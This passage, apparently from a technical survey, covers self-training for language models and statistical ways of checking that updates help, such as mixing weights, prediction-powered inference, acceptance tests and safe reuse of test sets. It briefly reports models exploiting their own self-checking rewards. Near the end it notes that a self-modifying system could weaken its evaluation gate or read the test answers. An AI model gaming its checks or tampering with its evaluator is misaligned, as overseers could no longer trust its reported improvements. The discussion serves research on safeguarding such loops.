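The largest gain on MMLU came with thinking turned off, and even after that gain the model did much worse than it had with thinking before training. Training may therefore have helped it directly answer some questions that it could previously answer only by reasoning. That wouldn't explain the gains on GSM8K, where the model was thinking both before and after training.

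Control experiments on MMLU suggest that the hint matters. The smaller model's accuracy was 40.6% without a hint and 40.2% with a hint from a different question on the same topic. It was 44.6% when the hint contained only the answer and 45.8% when it contained only the worked solution. Averaging the teacher's weights was also essential, since accuracy was only 38.1% when the teacher copied the student.

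The team also turned off both filters and replaced 75% of the candidate answers with wrong ones. The model's accuracy still rose from 37.5% to 40.8%, whereas fine-tuning directly on the wrong answers lowered it to 33.1%. A hint can have little effect on a teacher that rates it as unlikely. Wrong answers that the model already rates as likely are more dangerous, and this control doesn't isolate their effect.

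The filters let such mistakes through. Suppose the model writes the question 8 + 4 × 5, which it usually answers with 60. If the candidate answer is 28, which is correct, the model's careful second attempt gives 60, and the filters drop the question. If the candidate answer is 60, both checks agree with it. The student gives 60 in only 70% of tries, so eight tries all agree about 6% of the time, and the question will probably stay in the training set with the wrong hint.

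Sick and colleagues offer no guarantee, and they acknowledge that their checks measure consistency instead of correctness, so consistent errors still enter training. A simplified calculation shows why a proof would need something more. Suppose the hint is an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the teacher uses it exactly as probability theory prescribes. For 17 × 6, if the student gives 102 a probability of 60% and 92 a probability of 40%, the teacher might give 102 a probability of 75% after the hint 102 and 37.5% after the hint 92. The teacher's average for 102 is then 60%, the same as the student's, so the expected update is zero, as with training on unselected outputs. The actual gains must come from departures from this ideal, such as the filters, the averaged weights, or a model that reasons better with a hint than its unaided answers would imply. None of these is certain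 to make correct answers more likely.

The experiments include a clear case of harm. When the smaller model trained on topics from MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K together, its accuracy on the competition problems of MATH-500 fell from 56.5% to 51.6%. With only MMLU and HellaSwag topics it fell to 48.0%, but with MMLU and GSM8K topics it rose to 64.1%. More rounds didn't always help either. MMLU accuracy was 47.7% after seven rounds and 46.2% after both 12 and 20. In every test that varied the training settings, the default value had the best MMLU score, so the benchmark's labels may have guided the choice. Sick and colleagues leave the problem of deciding when to stop without using labels to future work.

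## Using a few labels to correct or weigh the self-trained model

A model's own answers can't show whether the answer it is most likely to give is right, but a small set of labelled examples provides some evidence. The labels can be used either to set how far to move from the old model towards the self-trained one, or to measure how wrong the pseudo-labels are so that training can allow for their errors.

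### Mixing the old and new predictions

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, start from a trained model, the teacher, whose training data are no longer available. The teacher predicts a number for each of a fresh set of unlabelled inputs, and a second model, the student, learns from those predictions. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the two:

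(1 − ξ)·teacher + ξ·student.

A weight of ξ = 0 returns the teacher and a weight of 1 returns the student. The weight can also be negative or greater than 1. For example, if the teacher predicts 10 and the student predicts 8, a weight of −0.5 gives 11, which moves the teacher's prediction further from the student's.

The best weight depends on three averages over new inputs and their true labels. R is the teacher's mean squared error, S is the student's, and C is the average product of their errors. If the two models' errors on an input are e and e′, the mixture's error is (1 − ξ)e + ξe′. Squaring this and averaging gives

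(1 − ξ)²R + 2ξ(1 − ξ)C + ξ²S.

The slope of this expression with respect to ξ is zero when

ξ = (R − C) / (R + S − 2C),

and the mixture's mean squared error is then

R − (R − C)² / (R + S − 2C).

The denominator equals the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions, so the formula works whenever they differ. Suppose that R = 1 and S = 1.2:

| C | Best weight | Error of the mixture |
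|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.975 |
| 1.05 | −0.5 | 0.975 |

The student is worse than the teacher in both cases, but the mixture is better than either. When C = 0.9, the two models' errors partly cancel. When C = 1.05, the student makes much the same errors as the teacher but larger ones, so moving away from the student reduces the errors.

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights, often produces this second pattern. Suppose a single input has a mean square of 1 and the true slope is 1. A penalty of λ = 0.25 then multiplies every fitted slope by 0.8, so the teacher learns a slope of 0.8, and a student trained on the teacher's predictions with the same penalty learns 0.64. Mixing the two with ξ = −1.25 gives 2.25 × 0.8 − 1.25 × 0.64 = 1, which is the true slope.

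With the exact best weight, the mixture is never worse than the teacher, and it is strictly better unless R = C, which happens only when the teacher's errors are uncorrelated with the student's differences from the teacher. Dang and colleagues show that ties are rare in ridge regression when the numbers of examples and features are large and grow in proportion. For all but finitely many teacher penalties, the mixture ties with the teacher at only finitely many student penalties.

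The main exception is a teacher with the best possible penalty. For isotropic inputs, whose features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best penalty is (p/n)·σ²/r². Here p is the number of features, n the number of labelled examples, σ² the variance of the noise and r² the sum of the squared true weights. No mixture improves on that teacher in the limit. With any other teacher penalty, some mixture does, whatever the student's penalty.

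### Why setting the weight requires labels

R, S and C all depend on true labels. To prove that unlabelled data can't replace these labels, Dang and colleagues compare two cases in which the inputs and both models' predictions are the same. In the first, the true label is the teacher's prediction plus random noise, so the best weight is 0. In the second, it is the student's prediction plus random noise, so the best weight is 1. A procedure that uses only the inputs and predictions must give the same weight in both cases, so it is off by at least one half in one of them, however much unlabelled data or computation it uses.

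The first world also rules out a worst-case guarantee. In that world, giving the self-trained model a weight of ξ adds ξ² times the mean squared difference between the models to the teacher's error, so the only safe weight is zero. Krijthe and Loog's theorem has an exception for squared loss, but it does not apply here because the labels can be any number, not just −1 or +1.

Someone who knew that the teacher's penalty was too large could still guess that the weight should be negative. But that requires knowing something about how the teacher's predictions relate to the truth, which can't be learned from the predictions alone.

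We can estimate R, S and C from a calibration set, a small set of labelled examples that neither model has trained on. We measure both models' errors on these examples, average the squares and products, and put the averages into the formula. This requires no further training. Under mild conditions, the estimated weight converges to the best one as the calibration set grows, however many features the models use.

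That guarantee is asymptotic, and a small calibration set can produce a weight that makes the mixture worse than the teacher. The mixture beats the teacher only if the estimated weight is between zero and twice the best weight. In the example where the best weight is 0.25, if the errors are normally distributed, the estimate falls outside this range nearly half the time with 20 calibration labels and about 11% of the time with 100. The mixture is better than the teacher on average only with more than about 40 labels. Fewer would be enough if the potential gain were larger than the 2.5% in this example.

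### Mixing in practice

Dang and colleagues tested the method on Blog Feedback, a standard data set for predicting how many comments a blog post will get. The teacher learned from 2,619 labelled posts with 280 features each, and the student learned from the teacher's predictions for 5,240 other inputs. At the best weight, the mixture had a lower error than either the teacher or the student. When the other inputs were real posts, this advantage disappeared near the teacher's best penalty.

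The mixture also helped when the student's inputs were random numbers instead of blog posts. The improvement comes from adjusting how strongly the penalty shrinks the teacher's weights, with labels setting the direction and size of the adjustment. It can't come from learning more about blogs, because random numbers contain no information about them. With the penalties held fixed, giving the student more unlabelled inputs sometimes raised the error of the best mixture.

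For classification, they prove that mixing teacher and student in logistic regression can help even when the student is no more accurate than the teacher. The teacher gives each input a label of 0 or 1 and gets the same fraction of each class wrong. The inputs are idealised, with any two from the same class equally similar and any two from different classes having nothing in common. A student trained on the teacher's labels in effect averages them over similar inputs. If the teacher is wrong slightly less than half the time, this averaging is too weak to correct any labels, so the student is no more accurate than the teacher. Some mixture of the two still classifies every input correctly in the limit of many inputs.

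For example, suppose the student gives an input from class 1 a 65% probability of belonging there if the teacher labelled it correctly, and 45% if the teacher labelled it wrongly. With a weight of 1.25 on the student's probability and −0.25 on the teacher's label, the mixed score is −0.25 × 1 + 1.25 × 0.65 = 0.56 for the correctly labelled input and −0.25 × 0 + 1.25 × 0.45 = 0.56 for the other. Both scores are above one half, so the mixture puts both inputs in class 1. The student had raised the wrongly labelled input's score from 0 to 0.45, which was not enough to correct the label, and the mixture raises it further.

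A similar theorem covers teachers that are wrong more than half the time. In that case, a mixture of two successive students classifies every input correctly, even though each student alone gets them all wrong. If all the true labels were swapped, the same mixture would always be wrong, so you need labels to tell which case applies.

An experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, used a linear classifier on features from a pretrained image network. The teacher learned from labels with a corruption rate of 20%, and a small calibration set determined the weight. Four of the nine penalties give a good picture of the results:

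| Penalty | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 52.9% | 54.0% | 57.7% | 35.9% |
| Student's accuracy | 53.8% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 2.3% |
| Mixture's accuracy | 54.9% | 57.4% | 59.0% | 43.1% |
| Estimated weight | 4.1 | 0.9 | −17.8 | −20.0 |

The mixture was the most accurate of the three at every penalty, and its advantage was largest when the teacher was badly tuned. The best mixture beat the best teacher by only 1.3 percentage points, and the mixture had calibration labels that the teacher did not. The weight of −20 was at the edge of the range the researchers searched.

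One could apply the same idea to a language model by mixing the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer. In the running example, self-training raised the probability of 102 from 0.60 to 0.95 and lowered the probability of 28 from 0.30 to 0.02. The weight on the new model that minimises log loss on these two questions is −0.32, which changes the old probabilities to 0.49 and 0.39. This improves log loss from 0.86 to 0.83 but worsens average pass@1 from 45.0% to 43.9%. A weight between 0 and 1 can't raise pass@1 above the better model's score, because the mixture's pass@1 is a weighted average of the two models' scores.

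### Distilling with the original labels

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026), covers the case where the teacher's labelled data are still available. The student trains on the same inputs as the teacher, with a loss that weights the true labels by 1 − ξ and the teacher's predictions by ξ. In ridge regression, predictions depend linearly on the labels, so this student is again a weighted sum of the teacher and a student trained only on the teacher's predictions.

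The guarantee here is stronger. Let R(λ) be the teacher's error on new data when its penalty is λ. For any training set, the best mixture of teacher and student has strictly lower error than the teacher whenever the slope R′(λ) is not zero and the two make different predictions. This holds without assumptions about how the data arose, even when the test inputs come from a different distribution.

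The proof uses the fact that, in ridge regression, the student's weights equal the teacher's weights plus λ times the rate at which the teacher's weights change as λ increases. In the earlier example, the teacher's slope is 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.8 at λ = 0.25 and changes at a rate of −0.64. Adding 0.25 × (−0.64) gives the student's slope of 0.64. Mixing in some of the student is like raising the teacher's penalty slightly, and giving the student a negative mixing weight is like lowering it. In the earlier formula, R − C = −λR′(λ)/2, so the best mixing weight is negative when a larger penalty would increase the error and positive when it would reduce it.

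Dang and colleagues have the training labels, so they can estimate the weight without a calibration set. They use generalised cross-validation, a formula that predicts a model's error on new data from its error on the training data. A strictly better weight exists for any data set, but the estimate is only guaranteed to converge to the best weight as the data set grows.

The method improves on a teacher with a poorly chosen penalty, but the same labels could also have been used to choose a better penalty. A fair baseline would be ridge regression with a tuned penalty. The best mixture can beat that baseline too under certain conditions, but not with isotropic inputs in the large-sample limit.

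### Subtracting the error of the pseudo-labels

We can use labelled examples to correct the training loss instead of adjusting the model after training. Ordinary self-training adds a loss on pseudo-labels to the loss on true labels, which makes the total a biased estimate of the loss we care about. Schmutz and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting the pseudo-label loss on the labelled examples.

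For a given model, let L be the average loss on n labelled examples with their true labels, and let H₁ be the average loss on the same examples with pseudo-labels. H₂ is the average pseudo-label loss on N unlabelled examples. The corrected estimate is

L + a·(H₂ − H₁),

where a sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that L = 0.60, H₁ = 0.25 and H₂ = 0.20. The labelled examples have a slightly higher pseudo-label loss than the others, which suggests that they are harder than average. With a = 1, the estimate is therefore a little below the labelled loss, at 0.55. Another way to get the same number is to start from the pseudo-label loss of 0.20 and add 0.35, the amount by which pseudo-labels understate the loss where we can check them.

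If chance alone determines which examples have labels, H₁ and H₂ have the same expected value, so a·(H₂ − H₁) averages to zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for every a, however bad the pseudo-labels are. This argument would fail if, for example, people labelled only the easy questions.

The choice of a does affect how much the estimate varies from one sample to another. Let V_L and V_H be the variances of the true loss and the pseudo-label loss across examples, and K their covariance. The variance of the estimate is

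(V_L − 2aK + a²V_H)/n + a²V_H/N.

Setting its slope to zero gives the best value,

a = N/(n + N) · K/V_H,

for which the variance is

(V_L/n)·(1 − ρ²·N/(n + N)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two losses. Without the correction, the variance is V_L/n. With 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples, a correlation of 0.8 makes the estimate as precise as one based on about 273 labels. A correlation of 0.3 makes it only as precise as one based on about 110.

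Confident mistakes can make the correlation low or negative. In the running example, the true loss is 0.51 on 17 × 6 and 1.20 on 8 + 4 × 5. The pseudo-label loss is also 0.51 on the first question but only 0.36 on the second, because the model is more confident in its wrong answer to the second than in its right answer to the first. If other questions followed this pattern, any positive a would make the estimate less precise.

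### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians use the same correction in prediction-powered inference, which estimates quantities such as a population average. They take the average of a few true labels, then add the average prediction on the unlabelled examples minus the average prediction on the labelled ones. The original version gives this difference full weight (a = 1). According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this is less precise than using the labels alone when the predictions' variance is more than twice their covariance with the true labels.

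*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by estimating the best a from the data. If the predictions are useless, the estimated a should be close to zero, so the method relies almost entirely on the labels. If they are good, it needs far fewer labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates that the number needed is multiplied by roughly 1 − ρ², so a correlation ρ of 0.8 reduces it by nearly two thirds.

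Angelopoulos and colleagues write that their confidence intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Their proof shows that as the number of labels tends to infinity, the estimated a, the weight given to the predictions, converges to the best value, for which the variance is no higher than with labels alone. When there are few labels, the same labels are used both to estimate the average and to choose a, and errors in a can outweigh the benefit of using the predictions.

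Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, work out exactly when this happens, assuming that unlabelled data are unlimited. If labels and predictions follow a joint normal distribution, the tuned method is better than the labels alone only when the correlation, ignoring its sign, is above

1/√(n − 2).

The threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 102. The possible loss is small, since completely useless predictions raise the variance by a factor of 1 + 1/(n − 1), or about 5% for 20 labels. Good predictions can reduce the variance by more than half. Using the predictions may well be a good bet, but there is no guarantee, and the choice depends on a belief about how good they are.

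Outside the normal case, estimating a and the average from the same labels also introduces a small bias. Cross-fitting removes the bias by using each half of the labels to choose a for the other half. But this leaves fewer labels for estimating a, which raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 labels.

Real data can require more labels than the normal formula suggests. Mani and colleagues tested both versions on data with predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. At that correlation, the formulas give a minimum of 4 labels without cross-fitting and 8 with it. In the experiment, the two versions needed about 10 and 20 labels, respectively, to beat using the labels alone.

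Without cross-fitting, the usual estimate of the tuned method's uncertainty is always lower than the estimate for the labels alone, even when the tuned method is less accurate. With 20 labels in the AlphaFold test, the tuned method's confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the wider intervals from labels alone.

### From a better loss estimate to a better model

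The corrected loss is unbiased for any fixed model, but training minimizes the estimated loss across many models. Any guarantee the correction gives for the resulting model depends on further conditions.

*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applies the correction with a fixed strength of a = N/(n + N). The method is called doubly robust because it benefits from all the data when the pseudo-labels are accurate and still converges to the right answer when they are not. Without the correction, wrong pseudo-labels can leave an error that no amount of data removes. For estimating an average, the mean squared error of the corrected estimate is at most 4/n times the sum of the variances of the labels and the predictions. Using the labels alone gives an error of 1/n times the variance of the labels, so the bound limits how much worse the corrected estimate can be but doesn't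 guarantee that it is no worse.

The analysis also requires the teacher to be independent of the labelled examples. If the teacher has memorised them, its pseudo-labels for those examples are perfect, so the measured bias is zero and the method becomes ordinary self-training, which leaves errors on new inputs uncorrected. For a language model, the correction must therefore use questions that the model supplying the pseudo-labels has not trained on.

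The subtraction can also let a flexible model lower the corrected loss without improving in general. Suppose that 8 + 4 × 5 is a labelled question with the true answer 28, and that the old model gave it the pseudo-label 60. With a = 1, the question contributes −ln p(28) + ln p(60) to the corrected loss, before averaging. This is 0.85 when p(28) is 0.3 and p(60) is 0.7, and −6.9 when they are 0.999 and 0.001. It falls without limit as p(60) approaches zero. In a small linear model, such a change would also affect the unlabelled examples and raise their loss. A large network may be able to change its answer to this question while barely changing the others. Schmutz and colleagues prove a bound for error on new data, but they assume that the losses are bounded, which rules out this case.

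They also had the small-sample problem. Estimating the best a from few labels gave unsatisfactory results, so they trained with fixed values of a. Their experiments still support the correction. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with one class much larger than the others, average accuracy across classes was 26.9% with 1,000 labels alone. Adding pseudo-labels reduced it to 22.0%, because the largest class dominated them. With the correction, it was 28.8%.

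They also corrected a version of FixMatch, a popular method that trains on confident pseudo-labels for distorted images. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, the results were:

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 62.6% | 28% |
| FixMatch, modified version | 69.3% | 23% |
| Modified version with the correction | 71.2% | 31% |
| FixMatch, original version | 71.9% | 29% |

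Without the correction, the modified version improved overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst class. The correction reversed that loss. However, these figures come from a single run, and the original, uncorrected FixMatch had the highest overall accuracy.

### Correcting updates to a language model

Large models learn through many small steps, each based on a gradient computed from a batch of examples, so recent work corrects the gradient instead of the total loss. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) uses

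labelled gradient + a·(pseudo-label gradient on unlabelled examples − pseudo-label gradient on labelled examples),

and adjusts a during training to keep the variance low. Suppose that, for one of the model's weights, the pseudo-labels push upwards by 0.30 on unlabelled questions and by 0.28 on labelled ones, while the true labels push downwards by 0.05. With a = 1, the corrected push is −0.05 + 0.30 − 0.28 = −0.03. The pseudo-labels would have moved this weight in the wrong direction, and a few labels were enough to reverse it.

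The correction works only through weights that affect many questions. It can't identify which pseudo-labels are wrong. If the model makes an unusual mistake on an unlabelled question and no labelled question involves anything similar, the correction doesn't fix that mistake.

Unlabelled data can also reduce the variance only so far. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that the variance of an unbiased gradient of this kind can't fall below v = σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, where σ² is the variance of the true gradient across examples, n is the number of labelled examples in the batch and ρ measures how closely the pseudo-label gradients follow the true ones. Adding unlabelled examples doesn't lower this limit. Reducing the variance further requires more labels, better pseudo-labels or accepting some bias.

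Frankel and colleagues accept some bias. With unlimited unlabelled data, their ideal gradient is a mixture of the best unbiased gradient and the plain pseudo-label gradient. The calculation is the same as for mixing two models. Let B² be the squared bias of the pseudo-label gradient and v the variance of the unbiased gradient. The best share for the unbiased gradient is then B²/(B² + v), and the mean squared error is that share times v. When B² and v are both 0.01, each gradient gets half the weight and the error is 0.005. If B² rises to 0.09, the unbiased gradient gets 90% of the weight and the error is 0.009.

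The mixture is always at least as accurate as the unbiased gradient if B² and v are known. In practice, the method has to estimate the shares from the labelled examples during training. Frankel and colleagues prove that the method's average error approaches that of the best fixed shares as the number of steps increases. They also prove that training approaches a point where the true gradient is small, up to a remainder set by the average error. Neither result compares the final model's accuracy with the starting model's.

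The proofs assume that every step uses a fresh random batch of labelled examples. With only a few hundred labels, training soon has to reuse them. The corrected gradient is then unbiased for the loss on those examples rather than on the whole population of questions, and the model can overfit the labelled examples.

In experiments on models of up to three billion parameters, covering human preferences and grade-school mathematics, the method did better than earlier semi-supervised methods. The theory behind all of these corrections uses training on the labels alone as its baseline. For a language model, that baseline can be worse than the starting model, because fine-tuning on a few dozen examples may damage abilities that those examples don't test. A corrected update could therefore match or beat training on the labels and still leave the model worse than it started.

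## Checking outputs and updates against something outside the model

A calculator gives 28 for 8 + 4 × 5, no matter how often a model answers 60. Self-training can use an outside check like this at two points. A program can check each answer before the model trains on it, or someone can test each updated model against the old one and keep it only if it passes. Checking the answers keeps mistakes out of the training data, but only testing the updated model can show whether the update made it worse.

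### Checking answers before training on them

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Integrating a function can be hard, but a program can check a proposed integral numerically at a sample of points, as the training system LADDER does. Another system, Absolute Zero, checks code by running it. AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into formal statements, so a proof checker could verify every step of a solution.

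A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Training on the answers a checker accepts raises the share of answers it accepts, as with any filter. If a sound checker also accepts every right answer, that share is pass@1, so a small enough training step raises pass@1 on the checked questions, on average.

A sound checker also rules out the false labellings that the impossibility results depend on, such as 60 for 8 + 4 × 5. But it can't supply answers that the model never produces. A model that gives the correct answer, 28, in 30% of tries has a 94% chance of giving it at least once in eight tries, but the chance falls to 15% if the model gives it in only 2% of tries.

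None of this protects performance on other tasks, because all tasks share the same weights. Let g and h be the gradients of pass@1 on the checked questions and on some other task. A small step of size η along g changes pass@1 on the checked questions by about η·(g·g), which is never negative, and on the other task by about η·(g·h), which can be negative. With two weights, g = (0.3, 0.1) and h = (−0.2, 0.4), a step of 0.1 raises pass@1 by 1 point on the checked questions and lowers it by 0.2 points on the other task. Larger losses occur in practice. Rath and colleagues' fine-tuning lowered pass@1 on hard competition problems although every training solution had passed a check.

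A check of the final answer can also let a bad method through. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. Training on the first solution could make the second mistake more likely. A proof checker avoids this problem by examining every step, but it can't confirm that the formal statement accurately translates the original question. Program tests check only the inputs they include.

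He and colleagues tested a weaker check, in which the model judges its own solutions. They used Countdown puzzles, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles and rewarded them whenever they judged their own solution correct. Both ended with higher accuracy than when the reward was the model's confidence. The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200, as the models began to exploit their own checking, then recovered and stayed above 50%. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80%. Training this version worked with both verification prompts the team tried, while training the base model worked with only one.

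He and colleagues describe this as external reward, but the checker was the model itself, and it made many mistakes. The experiment suggests that when checking is easy, a model's judgement is a better training signal than its confidence. It doesn't show what would happen on tasks where the model judges badly, and it doesn't guarantee that training won't make the model worse.

### Testing the new model against the old one

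An acceptance test treats the self-trained model as a candidate to replace the old one. Both models answer the same n labelled tasks, which are drawn from the distribution of tasks that matters to the user and which neither model has trained on. Let Dᵢ be the new model's score on task i minus the old model's score, so Dᵢ is 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average of the Dᵢ, written D̄, estimates the change in accuracy.

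No finite test can show that two models are exactly equal, so a practical test rules out a loss larger than some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point and the two models' scores differ on 10% of tasks. If the models are equally good, each Dᵢ has a variance of 0.1. The new model passes at 95% confidence if

D̄ − 1.645·√(0.1/n) > −0.01.

An equally good model has a D̄ above zero half the time, so it has an even chance of passing when the subtracted term equals 0.01. This requires n = 1.645² × 0.1/0.01², or about 2,700 tasks. For an 80% chance of passing, 1.645 is replaced with 1.645 + 0.842, which gives about 6,200 tasks.

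| Tasks on which the scores differ | Tasks needed for an even chance | Tasks needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 540 | 1,240 |
| 10% | 2,700 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 5,400 | 12,400 |

Testing both models on the same tasks takes far fewer labels. If each model had its own tasks and both scored 70%, an even chance of passing would require about 11,000 tasks per model. Even with shared tasks, common benchmarks are too small. If the old and new models score the same but disagree on 10% of tasks, the smallest loss that can be ruled out is about 2.3 points with the 500 problems of MATH-500 and about 9.5 points with the 30 questions of an AIME year.

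A stricter test requires evidence of improvement, so the right-hand side of the inequality becomes zero. The test then needs the same 6,200 tasks to give a model that is truly one point better an 80% chance of passing. An equally good model passes only 5% of the time.

Checking for smaller effects takes more tasks. With a fixed rate of disagreement, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of tasks. The number grows more slowly if smaller updates also change fewer answers, but only up to a point. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the expected number of test runs needed to validate an improvement must grow at least in inverse proportion to its size, regardless of how the procedure chooses its tasks or decides when to stop.

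### How small losses add up

A tolerance of one point per update means that ten accepted updates could lose ten points in total, even if every test result was correct. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) shows that requiring the average score to rise doesn't solve the problem if users care about particular kinds of task.

Suppose a model does arithmetic and translation. Each update gains 3 points in arithmetic and loses 2 in translation, so the average rises by half a point. If the rule allows any category to lose up to 2 points compared with the current model, every update passes. After ten updates, translation is 20 points below its starting level.

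Hamm and Zhang's remedy is to compare each category's score with a level that never falls. One version uses the original model's score and another uses the best score so far. If η is the tolerance and ε is the largest error in any estimated score, no category can fall more than η + 2ε below the chosen level, however many updates the rule accepts. The bound can be loose. With five categories, 1,000 tasks in each and 95% confidence, ε is about 5.5 points for a single decision, so a tolerance of 2 points guarantees only that no category loses more than about 13 points.

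They tested the idea on a loop in which a language model edits its own prompt. Without a fixed comparison, the average score rose, but in 13 of 30 runs at least one category had a clear loss at some point. Testing only the final prompt would have missed all of these losses. With either fixed comparison, none of the 30 runs had such a loss.

### Reusing the test set

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a worse model will pass. A test at 95% confidence has a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly one point worse. Across 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even with fresh tasks for each.

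Using the same tasks every time is worse, because later models can adapt to them. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each proposed model differs from the current one in its answer to only one of them. A rule that keeps any improvement will accept every change that happens to correct an answer. Eventually the model scores 100%, but it has learned nothing beyond those 1,000 answers. The formula for n no longer applies, because it requires a random sample of tasks that is independent of the models, and the models now depend on which tasks were drawn.

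*PACE* (2026) describes the usual rule of keeping whatever scores higher on a fixed set of tasks as a series of uncorrected significance tests. Drawing new tasks for each test would restore the guarantee, but a self-training loop rarely has a steady supply of labels. At 6,200 tasks per test, 30 rounds would need 186,000 labelled tasks.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method called REUSE that limits how much information from the test reaches the search. The procedure that proposes new models receives only the decision to accept or reject each one, never the scores or the tasks, so its next proposal can depend on the test set only through the history of those decisions. The possible comparisons, one for each possible history, are therefore fixed before the test set is used, and ordinary statistics can correct for their number.

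If one model is proposed per round, the number of histories with p acceptances before round t is C(t − 1, p). REUSE divides its total allowance for error, say 5%, among all of them. The smallest gain that it can reliably detect is about √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the rate of disagreement and δ is the allowance for one comparison. With 10,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, the formula gives:

| Round | Acceptances so far | Possible histories | Allowance for one comparison | Smallest detectable gain |
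|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 80 | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 in 120,000 | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1.3 million | 1 in 21 trillion | 2.5 points |

The allowance becomes tiny, but the smallest gain the test can detect grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. With probability at least 95%, every update accepted over the whole run improves the model on the distribution the test tasks came from.

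In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a language model proposed changes to a conventional classifier that predicts forest types, with 200 rounds per run and 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, the simple rule of keeping the best-scoring candidate accepted 75 changes that brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. These false acceptances were nearly a fifth of all its acceptances, while REUSE had none. They can't have done much lasting damage, because the final classifiers gained 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE. A simpler correction, which splits the allowance equally among all tests and ignores adaptation, also had no false acceptances. It gained only 2.35 points, probably because it leaves less of the allowance for the early rounds, when large improvements are available.

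### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of making any false acceptance during the whole run, where a false acceptance means accepting a new model that is worse than the old one or only as good.

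Let αₖ be the highest chance that test k accepts an update that lowers the model's true score, given everything that happened before the test. The chance of at least one false acceptance is then at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, so this sum must not exceed the chosen limit δ if the bound is to guarantee that limit. One option is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), because these values never add up to more than δ. With δ = 5%, αₖ is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. If performance is measured the same way throughout the run, there is at least a 95% probability that the model's true score never falls.

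The condition "given everything that has happened before" rules out simply reusing a test set. Wu and colleagues accept evidence from either new tasks for each test or a new random draw from a fixed pool, with repeats allowed. The second option needs no new tasks, but the guarantee covers only accuracy on that pool, and a model that has adapted to the pool may do worse elsewhere.

Strict control makes real improvements harder to accept. In one of their calculations, a test at the 5% level detected a modest improvement 29% of the time, but only 5% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test. They also prove that if the evidence available to each test is limited in a precise sense, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. The loop therefore eventually stops accepting updates, even if further improvements exist.

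In simulations with 40 rounds, the stricter rule led to a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test used the 5% level. This difference overstates the benefit over ordinary testing, because nearly all of it came from updates that had no effect. The stricter rule also ended with lower scores in all four settings and needed more test data.

### A validation margin and a cap on capacity

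Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, make a reused validation set safe by limiting which models the loop can reach. Their two-gate rule accepts a new model only if it belongs to a family fixed before anyone saw the validation set and lowers the validation error by at least 2ε + τ. τ is the required improvement in true error, and ε is large enough that, with high probability, every model in the family has a validation error within ε of its true error.

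The guarantee holds because the new model's true error is at most its validation error plus ε, and the old model's true error is at least its validation error minus ε. If validation error falls by at least 2ε + τ, true error therefore falls by at least τ. Because ε bounds the gap between validation and true error for every model in the family at once, it doesn't matter how the search chose the model or how often it used the test. The number of accepted updates is also limited, since each one lowers the true error by at least τ and the error can't fall below zero.

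The difficulty is that ε grows with the capacity of the family. It is roughly √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples and K is the family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension. If we ignore constants, a family with a capacity of 1,000 needs ten million examples to bring ε down to one percentage point. A family with a capacity of about a billion, which is plausible for a large network, would need ten trillion. Wang and colleagues claim that their worst-case guarantee requires the cap, but they don't claim that high-capacity models fail in practice.

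REUSE avoids this problem by correcting only for the models that a series of yes-or-no decisions could lead to, a much shorter list than every model the network could represent. But unlike the two-gate rule, it has to hide the scores from the search.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the system can't change the test. A system that can rewrite its own code could weaken the margin, raise the cap or read the test answers. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the gate stay fixed or that any change to it preserve the same limits, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of how to safeguard the gate itself. Wu and colleagues likewise place the evaluator, the test data and the record of past tests outside the part the system may modify.

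### TRUST

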